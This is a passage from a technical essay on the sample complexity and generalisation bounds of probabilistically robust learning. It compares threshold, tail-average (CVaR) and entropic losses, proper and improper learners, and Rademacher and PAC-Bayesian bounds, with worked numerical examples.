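Robey and colleagues start with a small number ρ₀ and k inputs, called centres, that are far enough apart for their neighbourhoods not to overlap. The class has one classifier for each subset of the centres, or 2ᵏ in all. Each classifier labels one thin sliver negative in the neighbourhood of each centre in its subset, and labels everything else positive. No two classifiers share a sliver. Each sliver contains at most a fraction ρ₀/k of the perturbations around its centre, so the fractions for one classifier's slivers add up to at most ρ₀.

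Suppose the correct label of every centre is positive. At a tolerance of zero, a classifier fails at any centre where it has a sliver. Since there is a classifier for every subset of the k centres, the losses on them can form every pattern of 0s and 1s, so the VC dimension of the losses is at least k.

If the tolerance is between ρ₀ and 1 − ρ₀, the slivers no longer affect whether a classifier passes. Every classifier passes on every positive input, because it mislabels at most a fraction ρ₀ of the perturbations. Every classifier fails on every negative input, because it mislabels almost all of them. All the classifiers therefore have the same loss on every input, so a learner can do equally well by choosing any of them.

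With k set to about log₂(1/ρ₀), this gives Proposition 4.2 of Robey and colleagues. For a given accuracy, the number of examples needed grows like log₂(1/ρ₀) at a tolerance of zero but is constant for tolerances between ρ₀ and 1 − ρ₀. The logarithm makes the difference modest. The construction has 11 centres for ρ₀ = 0.001 and 21 for ρ₀ = 0.000001. But with thinner slivers, k can be as large as we like for the same ρ₀, and so can the advantage of a positive tolerance.

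The proposition needs one correction. Robey and colleagues define sample complexity as the number of examples after which the lowest training loss in the class is close to the lowest expected loss. The logarithm disappears under that definition, because the classifier for the empty subset labels everything positive and is never worse than any other. Their proof does establish how many examples it takes for every classifier in the class to have a small generalisation gap, and that number grows with k.

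### A class that uses up the tolerance

Raman and colleagues use similar slivers but add a region on which every classifier is wrong. The smallest version has two centres, c₁ and c₂, both labelled positive, with uniform noise in a ball around each. In this example, the tolerance is ρ = 0.05.

Each ball contains a shared region with exactly 5% of the perturbations. It also contains two slivers, which we can give 1% of the perturbations each. We call the four classifiers h₀₀, h₁₀, h₀₁ and h₁₁, where the first digit is 1 if the classifier has a sliver near c₁ and the second is 1 if it has a sliver near c₂. Each classifier labels the shared regions and its own slivers negative, and everything else positive.

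| Classifier | Failure probability at c₁ | Failure probability at c₂ | Threshold loss at c₁ | Threshold loss at c₂ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| h₀₀ | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0 | 0 |
| h₁₀ | 0.06 | 0.05 | 1 | 0 |
| h₀₁ | 0.05 | 0.06 | 0 | 1 |
| h₁₁ | 0.06 | 0.06 | 1 | 1 |

The shared region already uses the whole tolerance, so adding any sliver puts a centre over the threshold. The losses on the two centres take all four possible patterns.

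The class of classifiers is still simple, with VC dimension 1. To have VC dimension 2, it would need two points that it can label in all four ways. A point in a shared region always gets a negative label, and a point outside the shared regions and the slivers always gets a positive one, so both points would have to lie in slivers. If the slivers belong to the same classifier, the two points always get the same label. If they belong to different classifiers, no classifier labels both points negative.

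On these two centres, the threshold losses have a Rademacher complexity of 1/2, the maximum. Without the cut-off, the averaged losses of the same classifiers are all either 0.05 or 0.06, so their complexity is only 0.005.

The construction works for any number of centres k, with 2ᵏ classifiers and 2ᵏ⁻¹ slivers in each ball. Each sliver contains at most (1 − ρ)/2ᵏ of the perturbations, so the slivers all fit next to the shared region whenever ρ is below 1. With 20 centres and ρ = 0.05, each sliver contains less than one perturbation in a million. Whether a classifier passes at a centre then depends on a difference in failure probability too small to detect by sampling a few thousand perturbations.

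### From many patterns to a failure to learn

A class can have a rich set of losses and still be learnable. In the class above, h₀₀ passes at both centres, so a learner that always returns it succeeds without any data. Raman and colleagues rule this out by keeping only classifiers that fail at a fixed number of centres.

The smallest case has three centres, all positive, and three classifiers that each fail at a different one. The data come from two of the centres with equal probability, and the learner doesn't know which two. The classifier that fails at the unused centre is perfect on these data.

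Suppose the learner sees a single example. It can avoid the classifier that fails at the centre it has seen, but it cannot tell which of the other two centres is unused. If the unused centre is equally likely to be any of the three, the learner picks the wrong classifier half the time. The wrong classifier has a threshold loss of 1/2, so the learner's expected loss is 1/4.

For a sample of n examples, the proof uses 3n centres and classifiers that each fail at exactly n of them, while the data come from only 2n of the centres. After n examples, at least 2n of the 3n centres remain unseen. A proper learner must return a classifier that fails at n centres, and in the best case these are all unseen. About half of them are among the 2n centres that supply the data, so the classifier fails at about n/2 of those 2n centres, and the learner's expected loss is again at least 1/4.

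A loss between 0 and 1 with mean at least 1/4 must exceed 1/8 with probability at least 1/7, because otherwise its mean would be below 1/7 + 6/7 × 1/8 = 1/4. This gives the result as Raman and colleagues state it. For every proper learner and every sample size n, there is a distribution on which some classifier in the class has zero threshold loss, but the learner's threshold loss exceeds 1/8 with probability at least 1/7.

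So far the class depends on the sample size n. To obtain a single class that cannot be learned from a sample of any size, Raman and colleagues combine a block of centres and classifiers for each n. They add errors so that the classifiers in each block fail at all the centres of the other blocks, and a learner gains nothing by choosing a classifier from the wrong block. The combined class still has VC dimension at most 1.

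"Unlearnable" here means that no single number of examples is enough for all distributions. The theorem shows this using a distribution that depends on the sample size. On any one such distribution, a learner that keeps collecting data eventually sees every centre in use and can then choose a perfect classifier.

### Why both results hold

Robey and colleagues prove that some class is easy to learn at tolerances of ρ₀ and above, and Raman and colleagues prove that for each tolerance there is some other class that no proper learner can learn. These results are compatible because neither covers all classes. However, they conflict with a broader claim in the introduction of Robey and colleagues, that the sample complexity of probabilistically robust learning "is the same as" that of ordinary learning, which is true of their example but not in general.

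In the easy class, all of a classifier's errors fit within the tolerance, but in the hard class the shared errors fill it exactly, so whether a classifier passes depends on the slivers. The hard class is also tied to one value of ρ. In the two-centre example, every classifier passes at both centres if the tolerance is 0.06 and fails at both if it is 0.04. The classifiers differ only when the tolerance is at least 0.05 but below 0.06. Raman and colleagues use this sensitivity in their positive results, which include a guarantee for a learner that trains at a slightly stricter tolerance than the one used to judge it.

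Neither result describes trained networks. A practical network class is far richer than either construction, which can make proper learning easier as well as harder. If we add the classifier that labels everything positive to the class of Raman and colleagues, a proper learner can return it and be perfect on all of the hard distributions. Almost any neural network can represent that classifier. A learner that minimises the training loss could still fail, because many bad classifiers also fit the sample perfectly, and the theorem doesn't address which of the perfectly fitting classifiers training tends to select.

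The impossibility also requires infinitely many possible perturbations. Raman and colleagues show that if there are only K, minimising the threshold loss on the training data works, with a number of examples proportional to the VC dimension times log K. This result covers digital images. A change of at most 8 brightness levels in either direction allows 17 values for each of the 3,072 numbers in a CIFAR-10 photograph, so K is 17 to the power 3,072. Its logarithm is about 8,700, far too large a factor for a useful guarantee.

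### The worst-case result behind the construction

The theorem of Raman and colleagues adapts an earlier one for the worst-case loss. In *VC Classes are Adversarially Robustly Learnable, but Only Improperly*, Montasser, Hanneke and Srebro (2019) proved that there is a class of VC dimension at most 1 that no proper learner can learn under that loss, with the same constants of 1/8 and 1/7. The classifiers in the earlier proof err at isolated points near the centres instead of on slivers.

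Continuous noise hits such points with probability zero, so the class of Montasser and colleagues causes no difficulty under the threshold loss, even at a tolerance of zero. Raman and colleagues show that measuring robustness by probability still doesn't remove the problem altogether. This is harder to show, because the errors must be large enough to cross the threshold without making the class itself complex.

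*Simplifying Adversarially Robust PAC Learning with Tolerance* (2025) gives the learner a margin in the attack radius by judging it on attacks within radius r but comparing it with the best classifier for a somewhat larger radius. Proper learners still cannot learn some classes of VC dimension 1. A margin in the radius is therefore not enough in general for proper learning under the worst-case loss, although a margin in the tolerance is enough under the threshold loss.

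### Learners that may leave the class

The three-centre example becomes easy if the learner can return a majority vote of the three classifiers. Only one classifier is wrong on each sliver, so the other two outvote it. The vote is wrong only on the shared regions, which contain exactly 5% of the perturbations, so it passes at all three centres. A learner that returns this vote is improper because the vote is not in the class.

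Montasser and colleagues proved that an improper learner can learn every class of finite VC dimension under worst-case robustness, whatever the set of allowed perturbations. Their method combines classifiers into a majority vote that is correct on every allowed perturbation of every training example. However, the number of training examples their bound requires can grow exponentially with the VC dimension.

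Montasser (2026), in *Bagging Robustly Learns VC Classes with Linear Sample Complexity*, removed the exponential. The method draws many random resamples of the training data, fits a classifier to each one by minimising the worst-case training loss, and takes a majority vote. If the class has VC dimension V and contains a classifier with zero worst-case loss, the vote's worst-case loss after n examples is at most of order

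( V + log(1/δ) ) / n,

with probability at least 1 − δ. The proof relies on the order of two operations. Each fitted classifier may have some perturbation near a new input that defeats it, so its own worst-case loss can stay high however much data it gets. But the classifiers tend to fail at different perturbations. For most new inputs, no single perturbation defeats more than a small share of them, and an attacker has to defeat half of them at once to change the vote.

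The number of classifiers in the vote depends on the dual VC dimension, which is the largest number of classifiers in the class whose labels can form every possible pattern as the input varies. It equals V for many natural classes but can be as high as 2ⱽ⁺¹ − 1, or 2,047 for V = 10. Montasser proves that this dependence is sometimes unavoidable. Suppose a learner can use the class only by fitting classifiers in this way, and it fits fewer of them than the dual VC dimension. For some classes, its worst-case loss is then above 1/5 with probability at least 1/3, no matter how many examples it has. *Adversarially Robust PAC Learning with Optimal VC Rates* (2026) presents another learner for the worst-case loss, which does not have to be given the complexity of the class or the noise level.

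These guarantees carry over only weakly to the threshold loss. The threshold loss never exceeds the worst-case loss, so a vote with a low worst-case loss also has a low threshold loss. However, the worst-case guarantee is relative to the best worst-case loss in the class. Every classifier in the class of Raman and colleagues is wrong on the shared regions, so that best loss is 1 on the hard distributions and the guarantee is vacuous.

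The voting argument also weakens at a positive tolerance. Suppose every voter is wrong on at most a share ρ of the perturbations around an input. The vote is wrong wherever at least half of the voters are, which can be a share of up to 2ρ. With three voters that each fail on 5% of the perturbations, the vote can fail on 7.5%, and with many voters it can approach 10%. A vote among classifiers that each meet the tolerance ρ may therefore exceed it. Raman and colleagues prove no general result for improper learners at a positive tolerance, so their theorem does not settle whether going outside the class is always enough.

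### The cost in accuracy is a separate question

Robey and colleagues' second theoretical result in favour of probabilistic robustness, Proposition 4.1, concerns accuracy. There are two classes, centred at μ and −μ, and each input is its class centre plus Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 1 in each of its d values. The perturbations are uniform in a ball whose radius ε is smaller than the length of μ.

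A linear classifier passes at an input if at most a share ρ of the ball around it lies on the wrong side of the decision boundary. The input must therefore be at least some distance v from the boundary, where v is the distance from the centre of the ball to a flat cut that slices off a share ρ of its volume. Requiring this has the same effect on the error rate as moving both class centres a distance v towards the boundary. If the two classes are equally common, the lowest threshold loss that a linear classifier can achieve is

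Φ( −(‖μ‖₂ − v) ),

where Φ(t) is the probability that a standard Gaussian variable is below t. Without perturbations, v is 0. Against an attacker, v is the full radius ε. For a tolerance between 0 and 1/2, v is approximately ε·Φ⁻¹(1 − ρ)/√d, because almost all of the volume of a high-dimensional ball lies close to any flat cut through its centre. The cost in accuracy therefore shrinks like 1/√d for any positive tolerance, but it doesn't shrink at all when the tolerance is zero.

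The table gives the lowest achievable loss when μ has length 2 and ε is 1.

| Number of input values d | No perturbations | Tolerance 0.05 | Tolerance 0.001 | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 2.3% | 3.3% | 4.5% | 15.9% |
| 3,072 | 2.3% | 2.4% | 2.6% | 15.9% |

The result assumes the radius of the ball stays fixed as d grows, so the noise in each input value shrinks. If the noise per input value stays fixed, ε grows like √d and v stays roughly constant. The penalty for tolerating random noise then doesn't vanish in high dimensions, although it remains far below the penalty for withstanding an attack of the same length.

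Proposition 4.1 compares the best classifiers for a known distribution. It involves no training sample, so it implies nothing about the generalisation gap or how many examples a learner needs to find a good classifier. A class can contain a good classifier that a learner may fail to find from few examples. In the three-centre example, the best achievable threshold loss is zero, but a proper learner with one example has an expected loss of 1/4.

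In the CIFAR-10 experiments of Robey and colleagues, a network trained on their tail-average loss classified 93.82% of clean test photographs correctly, compared with 94.38% after ordinary training and 84.38% after adversarial training with PGD. It also passed the threshold at a tolerance of 0.01 on 88.55% of the test photographs, about nine percentage points more than the ordinarily trained network. Robey and colleagues report these figures only for test data, so we can't tell how large the gap between training and test performance was.

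## Which smoother losses restore the guarantee, and at what price?

The hard classes in the previous section depend on the jump in the threshold loss. Raman and colleagues prove that proper learning becomes possible again if the loss changes gradually with p.

Write the loss on an input as φ(p), and suppose φ is λ-Lipschitz, so that a change in p changes the loss by at most λ times as much. Their theorem covers every class of finite VC dimension V and every perturbation distribution. The learner returns the classifier with the lowest average of φ(p) on the training data. With probability at least 1 − δ, its expected loss is within ε of the lowest in the class if the number of examples is at least of order

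( Vλ² log(λ/ε) + log(1/δ) ) / ε².

(Here ε is a permitted excess loss, not the length of a perturbation. Raman and colleagues measure the slope in the margin 1 − 2p, so their constant is half of λ.)

The proof bounds the Rademacher complexity R̂(G) of the losses in three steps. By the contraction inequality, R̂(G) is at most λR̂(P), where P contains the failure-probability function p of each classifier. Since p is an average over noise, R̂(P) is at most the complexity of ordinary 0-1 errors on noisy inputs, averaged over the noise. Finally, a class of VC dimension V can produce at most (en/V)^V patterns of errors on any n fixed inputs, far fewer than 2ⁿ when n is large, so the complexity of the errors is at most √( V log(en/V) / (2n) ).

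With enough examples, the Rademacher bound puts every classifier's training loss within ε/2 of its expected loss. The classifier with the lowest training loss therefore has an expected loss at most ε above the best classifier's, because its own training loss can be at most ε/2 too low and the best classifier's at most ε/2 too high.

A finite VC dimension is sufficient here but not always necessary. Raman and colleagues consider classifiers that label a number x by the sign of sin(ωx), with one classifier for each ω. This class has infinite VC dimension. Suppose the noise multiplies x by a random number between −1 and 1. Positive and negative signs are then equally likely, so every classifier with ω ≠ 0 has p = 1/2 at every x ≠ 0. Learning is easy because nearly all the classifiers behave identically under this noise.

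### The tail-average loss is a ramp

The formula for CVaR simplifies for the 0-1 loss. When α is between 0 and 1, only failing perturbations contribute to the expectation, and the quantity to minimise becomes

α + p(1 − α)/ρ.

This is linear in α, so its minimum over [0, 1] is at an endpoint, either p/ρ at α = 0 or 1 at α = 1. No α outside this range gives a smaller value. The tail-average loss is therefore the ramp min(1, p/ρ). Its slope is at most 1/ρ, so the theorem applies with λ = 1/ρ.

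Bungert, García Trillos and colleagues (2023) note in *It begins with a boundary* that this ramp is the smallest concave function of p above the threshold loss. Concavity also helps in proving that a best classifier exists. They prove this for the ramp when the classifier can be any measurable division of the inputs into two classes, but they have no such proof for the threshold loss.

The threshold loss also counts a picture as a success when the classifier mislabels the clean version but gets nearly all noisy versions right. Bungert and colleagues fix this by setting the loss to 1 whenever the clean picture is misclassified. The ramp loss stays learnable with the same fix. The complexity of the larger of two losses is at most the sum of their complexities, so the fix adds at most the complexity of ordinary classification.

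### What a slope of 1/ρ costs

At ρ = 0.01 the slope is 100, compared with 1 for the averaged loss, so the contraction inequality makes the complexity term 100 times larger. That term shrinks roughly as 1/√n, so matching the averaged loss's precision takes about 100², or 10,000, times as many examples. At ρ = 0.05 it takes about 400 times as many.

Take linear classifiers on nine input values, which have VC dimension 10. The steps above limit the complexity term 2R̂(G) to λ√( 2V log(en/V) / n ). Getting it below 0.1 takes about 17,000 examples for the averaged loss and about 370 million for the tail-average loss at ρ = 0.01. (The ratio is more than 10,000 because of the logarithm.)

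The 1/ρ² factor seems to come mostly from the proof, not from the learning problem. When there are only K possible perturbations, Raman and colleagues get a factor of log K instead, by counting how many ways the class can label all the perturbed inputs at once. They don't apply this method to the ramp under continuous noise, but it works there too.

Around each training input, there is a finite list of K perturbations on which every classifier in the class fails at nearly its true rate. (This is ordinary uniform convergence, applied to the perturbations of one input.) If the rates on the lists are within γρ of the true ones, using them changes the ramp by at most γ. The class can produce at most (enK/V)^V patterns of errors on the nK perturbed inputs, so

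2R̂(G) ≤ 2γ + √( 2V log(enK/V) / n ).

The list length K grows roughly like 1/(γρ)² as the tolerance γ shrinks, but K appears only inside the logarithm. In the example with V = 10 and ρ = 0.01, we can take γ = 0.01 and lists of 100 billion perturbations. About 110,000 training examples then bring the complexity term below 0.1, instead of 370 million. The lists are used only in the proof, so the learner does not have to sample them.

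Both versions of the bound are still vacuous for large image networks, because a network that can fit every possible labelling of its training images has a VC dimension at least as large as the number of images.

### Judging at a looser tolerance than in training

Someone who cares about the threshold loss itself can use a ramp without training on it. Suppose we want few new inputs with p above 0.05, and we count a training input as a failure if its p is above 0.01. A ramp that is 0 up to p = 0.01 and reaches 1 at p = 0.05 lies between the two threshold losses and has slope 1/(0.05 − 0.01) = 25.

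| Failure probability p | Threshold loss, ρ = 0.05 | Ramp from 0.01 to 0.05 | Threshold loss, ρ = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.02 | 0 | 0.25 | 1 |
| 0.03 | 0 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 0.05 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.06 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Raman and colleagues call the argument "sandwich uniform convergence". The share of new inputs that fail at 0.05 is at most the expected ramp loss. The Rademacher bound relates the expected ramp loss to the training ramp loss, which is at most the share of training inputs that fail at 0.01. With probability at least 1 − δ, every classifier in the class therefore satisfies

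(share of new inputs with p > 0.05) ≤ (share of training inputs with p > 0.01) + 50 R̂(P) + 3√( log(2/δ) / (2n) ).

The 50 is twice the slope. The inequality holds however the classifier was trained, and nobody has to compute the ramp loss.

If the learner minimises the number of training failures at 0.01, it also gets a guarantee relative to the best classifier. Its failure rate at 0.05 on new data is at most ε above the lowest failure rate at 0.01 that any classifier in the class achieves. For general tolerances ρ* < ρ, the theorem requires a number of examples of order

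( V/(ρ − ρ*)² · log( 1/((ρ − ρ*)ε) ) + log(1/δ) ) / ε².

With tolerances of 0.01 and 0.05, the slope is 25, so the guarantee needs 625 times as many examples as it does for the averaged loss. Raising the stricter tolerance to 0.04 would increase the slope to 100 and the factor to 10,000. The counting argument reduces these factors too.

Counting failures at a stricter tolerance also raises the bound by an amount that more data can't remove. For the ordinarily trained CIFAR-10 network of Robey and colleagues, 15.8% of test photographs fail at a tolerance of 0.05 and 20.8% at 0.01. If the training figures differed by as much, the bound would be five percentage points too high even with unlimited data.

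The hard class from the previous section shows the limits of both approaches. In the two-centre example, every classifier has p of at least 0.05 at both centres, so the tail-average loss at ρ = 0.05 and the threshold loss at 0.01 are 1 for all of them. The smoother losses make the class learnable by no longer distinguishing between its members. A learner can match the best classifier by returning any of them, so the guarantee is vacuous.

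### What worst-case training guarantees

Setting the stricter tolerance to zero gives a result about adversarial training. The ramp min(1, p/ρ) lies between the threshold loss at ρ and the worst-case loss, because an input with p above 0 has at least one failing perturbation. Raman and colleagues show that if a learner minimises the worst-case loss on the training data, its threshold loss at ρ on new data is at most ε above the lowest worst-case loss in the class. The number of examples needed is of the same order as before, with ρ in place of ρ − ρ*.

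Montasser and colleagues proved that the same learner can fail to achieve worst-case robustness on new data, however many examples it has. It can therefore become robust to most perturbations without achieving the worst-case robustness it trains for. The guarantee holds for any fixed distribution over the allowed perturbations, so the learner doesn't need to be given that distribution. More data also allows a stricter tolerance, since the formula implies that four times as many examples roughly halve ρ.

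In practice, the guaranteed bound is high. In the experiments of Wang, Webb and Rainforth, the adversarially trained network failed under attack on 32.7% of its training photographs, so this argument cannot give a bound below 32.7% on its threshold loss. For a network trained in a similar way, Robey and colleagues found that only 17.7% of test photographs failed at a tolerance of 0.01.

Raman and colleagues also apply the sandwich to the attack radius, training against a larger set of perturbations than they use for evaluation. For each perturbation in the smaller set, the larger set must contain a ball of some fixed radius that includes the perturbation and on which the classifier's label doesn't change. This condition rules out isolated failures, so the result is consistent with some classes remaining unlearnable even with a margin in the radius. Linear classifiers satisfy the condition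 when they are trained against attacks of length up to 3r and evaluated against attacks of length up to r. The number of examples needed is then proportional to the VC dimension times the number of values in each input.

### How Robey and colleagues train on the tail-average loss

The 0-1 loss gives no gradient to train on, so Robey and colleagues use the tail-average of the cross-entropy loss. Each picture in a batch has its own cut-off α. The algorithm draws M random perturbations of the picture and finds the share s of them whose loss is at least α. It then changes α by

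−η(1 − s/ρ),

where η is a step size. The cut-off rises when s is above ρ and falls when s is below it, so with small enough steps it settles where about a fraction ρ of the losses lie above it. After T such steps, the algorithm updates the network's weights using only the perturbations with losses above α. The search for α is a convex problem for any network, whereas an attacker's search for the worst perturbation is not.

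A misclassified input has a cross-entropy loss of at least 0.69, so the tail-average cross-entropy divided by 0.69 is at least as large as the ramp min(1, p/ρ). If the tail-average cross-entropy has a mean of 0.07 over the training pictures, at most about 10% of them can fail at tolerance ρ. The Rademacher bound for the ramp still holds with this larger training loss, so the guarantee covers networks trained this way, provided the complexity term is small enough.

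The experiments used M = 20 draws, and taking more than ten steps for α made little difference. The worst 5% of 20 draws is a single draw, so for any tolerance of 0.05 or less, the exact minimum over α is the largest of the 20 losses. Training at a tolerance of 0.01 therefore has the same target as training at 0.05.

Robey and colleagues trained with values of ρ from 0.01 to 4 and were surprised that larger values tended to give more robust networks. They suggest that training may be unstable at small ρ, which their step size of η = 1 could explain. At ρ = 0.01, if all 20 losses are above α, the first step raises α by 99, and each of the next nine lowers it by at most 1. This leaves α far above any typical loss, so no perturbation contributes to the weight update. When ρ is above 1, α falls at every step. Once it is below all the losses, every perturbation counts equally, and the method becomes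 ordinary training on the averaged loss with smaller steps. The ρ used in training is therefore better treated as a tuning parameter than as the tolerance the network will meet.

### The entropic variant

Another way to emphasise bad perturbations is the tilted loss, also called the entropic risk,

(1/t) log E[ exp(tℓ) ],

which moves from the average towards the worst case as t grows. For the 0-1 loss it equals (1/t) log(1 + p(eᵗ − 1)), with a slope of (eᵗ − 1)/t at p = 0. The theorem of Raman and colleagues therefore covers it, but the price grows exponentially with t. At t = 5 the slope is already 29. Robey and colleagues object that its gradients become unstable for large t and that no value of t corresponds to a particular tolerance.

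The entropic value-at-risk, which *PRASS* uses for robust training, reintroduces the tolerance ρ. It adds log(1/ρ)/t to the tilted loss and takes the minimum over t. For the 0-1 loss with failure probability p, the result is the largest q with kl(q‖p) ≤ log(1/ρ), where kl is the divergence between two biased coins used in the PAC-Bayesian bound. Like the tail-average loss, it reaches 1 when p equals ρ, but it is much larger when p is small. At ρ = 0.05, an input with p = 0.001 has an entropic value-at-risk of 0.53 and a tail-average loss of 0.02. The slope grows without limit as p approaches 0, so the theorem doesn't apply directly.

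### Learning bounds for the worst data points

Several papers prove learning bounds for CVaR, but for a different tail. Lee, Park and Shin (2020), in *Learning Bounds for Risk-sensitive Learning*, study the mean loss over the worst fraction of data points, not over the worst perturbations of each point. Writing ρ for that fraction, with losses between 0 and 1, they prove that the CVaR on new data and on the training data differ by at most

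(1/ρ) · ( 2R + (2 + √log(2/δ)) / √n )

for every model in the class, where R is the Rademacher complexity averaged over possible samples. Here 1/ρ multiplies the allowance for an unlucky sample as well as the complexity. With 50,000 examples, δ = 0.05 and ρ = 0.01, the allowance alone is 1.75, so the bound is vacuous even for a class with a single model. In the bound for perturbations, 1/ρ multiplies only the complexity.

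*Risk-Averse Decision-Focused Learning* (2026) has a similar Rademacher bound for models whose forecasts feed into decisions. The loss is regret, which measures how much worse a decision is than the best one in hindsight. The tail is again over data points, and the bound again has a factor of one over the tail fraction.

Mhammedi, Guedj and Williamson (2020), in *PAC-Bayesian Bound for the Conditional Value at Risk*, get a milder dependence on ρ, also for a tail over data points. If Ĉ is the CVaR on the training data and K is the divergence KL(Q‖Q₀) plus a small logarithmic term, the main terms of their bound are

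Ĉ + √( 27ĈK / (5ρn) ) + 27K / (5ρn).

With ρ inside the square root, going from ρ = 1 to ρ = 0.01 requires 100 times as many examples, rather than 10,000 times as many. If the training CVaR is zero, only the last term remains, but it can still be large. For the ordinary loss, a divergence of 5,000 with 50,000 examples and no training errors gave a bound of 0.095. With the same divergence and number of examples, the last term here is 10.8 at ρ = 0.05.

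The two kinds of tail can rank models in opposite ways. For example, model A might fail on 3% of the perturbations of every input, while model B always fails on 3% of inputs and never on the rest. At ρ = 0.05, if we average the loss over the worst 5% of each input's perturbations and then over all inputs, A has a loss of 0.6 and B has 0.03. If we instead average each input's loss over all the noise and then take the average over the worst 5% of inputs, A has 0.03 and B has 0.6.

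The bounds for data points still give an indirect guarantee for perturbations if we add one random perturbation to each training picture and treat the noisy pictures as the data. CVaR over this pool uses a single cut-off α for all pictures, while the tail-average loss uses the best α for each picture, so the pooled CVaR is never lower than the tail-average loss. For the 0-1 loss, the pooled CVaR is the averaged loss divided by the tolerance ρ, capped at 1. An averaged loss of 2% therefore guarantees that at most 40% of inputs fail at ρ = 0.05, but guarantees nothing at ρ = 0.01.

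## What can PAC-Bayesian bounds guarantee?

The bounds in the earlier sections are vacuous for large image networks. PAC-Bayesian bounds can be tighter because they average over models and measure complexity only by the divergence KL(Q‖Q₀) between the posterior Q and the prior Q₀. They hold for any loss between 0 and 1, so the threshold loss needs no smoothing.

### Where the penalty comes from

A model fixed in advance rarely does much better on a sample than on new data. If L̂(h) is the training loss of model h and L(h) its expected loss, then averaging over possible samples of n examples gives

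E[ exp( n·kl(L̂(h)‖L(h)) ) ] ≤ 2√n,

where kl is the divergence between two biased coins. Q₀ doesn't depend on the sample, so the inequality still holds if we also average over models drawn from Q₀. By Markov's inequality, with probability at least 1 − δ we get a sample for which the average of the exponential under Q₀ is at most 2√n/δ.

The remaining step moves from Q₀ to Q. For any function f of the model,

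E_Q[ f(h) ] ≤ KL(Q‖Q₀) + log E_Q₀[ exp(f(h)) ].

Setting f(h) = n·kl(L̂(h)‖L(h)), dividing by n and using the convexity of kl gives the bound from the first section:

kl( L̂(Q)‖L(Q) ) ≤ ( KL(Q‖Q₀) + log(2√n/δ) ) / n.

Models with a misleadingly low training loss are rare under Q₀, and Q can give them more probability only by diverging from Q₀. The argument does not restrict how we choose Q, so Q need not come from Bayes' rule. *PAC-Bayes Analysis Beyond the Usual Bounds* (2020) calls Q₀ an "analytical device" that the learning algorithm need not use.

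With 60,000 training examples, a divergence of 5,000 and 95% confidence, the logarithmic term is 9.2, so the square-root form of the penalty is √(5,009.2/120,000), or about 0.20. Nearly all of it comes from the divergence, so reducing the allowed failure probability from 5% to one in a million would raise the penalty only from 0.2043 to 0.2045.

If the training loss is 5%, the square-root form limits the expected loss to 25.4%, and the kl form limits it to 18.9%.

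Q₀ and Q can be Gaussian distributions centred on a network's starting and trained weights, with standard deviation s in each weight. If training moves the weights a distance D, the divergence is D²/(2s²). A distance of 10 with s = 0.1 gives 5,000. Doubling s reduces the divergence to 1,250 and the penalty to 0.10, but usually raises the training loss because every prediction comes from a noisier network. A good bound therefore requires a network that still predicts well when its weights change at random.

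### The bound on the hard class

Raman and colleagues proved that no proper learner can learn certain simple classes under the threshold loss. A PAC-Bayesian bound applies to those classes too, but its divergence term grows as fast as the sample size.

Their construction for n examples has 3n centres. Each classifier fails at exactly n centres, and the data come from 2n of the 3n. Let Q₀ give every classifier equal weight. Suppose the n examples come from n different centres, and let Q give equal weight to the classifiers that pass at all of them. For large n, the class contains roughly 6.75ⁿ classifiers, of which roughly 4ⁿ pass, so the divergence of Q from Q₀ is about n·log(6.75/4), or 0.52n.

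Dividing by n gives 0.52 for any amount of data. The training loss is zero, and the bound limits the expected threshold loss to about 41%. Half of the centres in the data distribution are unseen, and a classifier drawn from Q fails at half of those, so the true value is 25%. The bound is correct and not vacuous, but it cannot approach zero in this construction because the expected loss doesn't.

### The same penalty from Rademacher complexity

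A bound of this kind also follows from Rademacher complexity. *Hypothesis Set Stability and Generalization* (2019) gives a short derivation that treats each distribution Q whose divergence from Q₀ is at most μ as a single model. That model's loss on an example is the average loss under Q.

The inequality that moved from Q₀ to Q works here too. For any t > 0, applying it to t times the signed sum of losses shows that the complexity of this collection is at most

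μ/(nt) + t/2.

The best choice is t = √(2μ/n), which limits the complexity to √(2μ/n). The Rademacher bound doubles this, so with 60,000 examples and a divergence of 5,000, the penalty is 0.82, four times the direct PAC-Bayesian one. An easy way to remove part of the difference is to subtract 1/2 from every loss. This leaves the complexity unchanged but replaces t/2 with t/8, which lowers the penalty to 0.41.

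So far μ has to be fixed in advance. The published theorem covers every Q at once, with a penalty of about 4.6·√(KL(Q‖Q₀)/n) plus a small term for the confidence level. In the example this comes to 1.33, so the bound is vacuous. In return, the theorem removes a term of order √(log n/n), but that hardly matters when the divergence is in the thousands.

*Fast-rate PAC-Bayes Generalization Bounds via Shifted Rademacher Processes* (2019) credits Kakade, Sridharan and Tewari with this "Rademacher viewpoint". It notes that their penalty shrinks only like 1/√n, while the best PAC-Bayesian bounds can shrink like 1/n when the training loss is small. It then tries to get the faster rate from Rademacher arguments.

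In this derivation, a huge class of networks can have a useful bound because every Q in the collection spreads its weight over many networks, which keeps the complexity small. A single network corresponds to a distribution with all its weight on one point. This distribution's divergence from Gaussian noise is infinite, so no single network belongs to the collection, however large μ is.

### Noise on the weights is not noise on the input

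The perturbation distribution changes the input and the posterior Q changes the weights, a distinction that *Principal Eigenvalue Regularization for Improved Worst-Class Certified Robustness of Smoothed Classifiers* (2025) also draws. However, input noise can have the same effect as noise in the network's parameters. For example, adding noise u to the input is equivalent to adding W₁u to the first layer's biases, where W₁ is that layer's weight matrix. *Rényi Sharpness* (2025) uses a similar equivalence. Its noise is a randomly rotated, scaled copy of the input, so adding it is equivalent to multiplying the first layer's weights by a random matrix.

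In the bound, input noise is part of the loss and doesn't affect the divergence, while weight noise keeps the divergence finite. If we add noise only to the inputs of an ordinary trained network, its weights stay fixed and the divergence is infinite. Rewriting the input noise as noise on the first-layer biases doesn't help, because all the other weights remain fixed. A PAC-Bayesian guarantee of probabilistic robustness therefore needs weight noise as well as input noise.

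### Averaged robustness for majority votes

In *A PAC-Bayes Analysis of Adversarial Robustness*, Viallard, Vidot and colleagues (2021) applied these bounds to randomly perturbed inputs. Their models are majority votes for problems with two classes, +1 and −1. Each voter returns a number between −1 and 1, Q gives the voters' weights, and the majority vote is the sign of the weighted average.

They define two risks. The "averaged adversarial risk" is the probability that the vote mislabels a new input after one random perturbation. Despite its name, it is the averaged loss, the mean of p over inputs. The stricter "averaged-max adversarial risk" is the probability that at least one of m random perturbations makes the vote fail. For an input with failure probability p, that probability is

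1 − (1 − p)^m.

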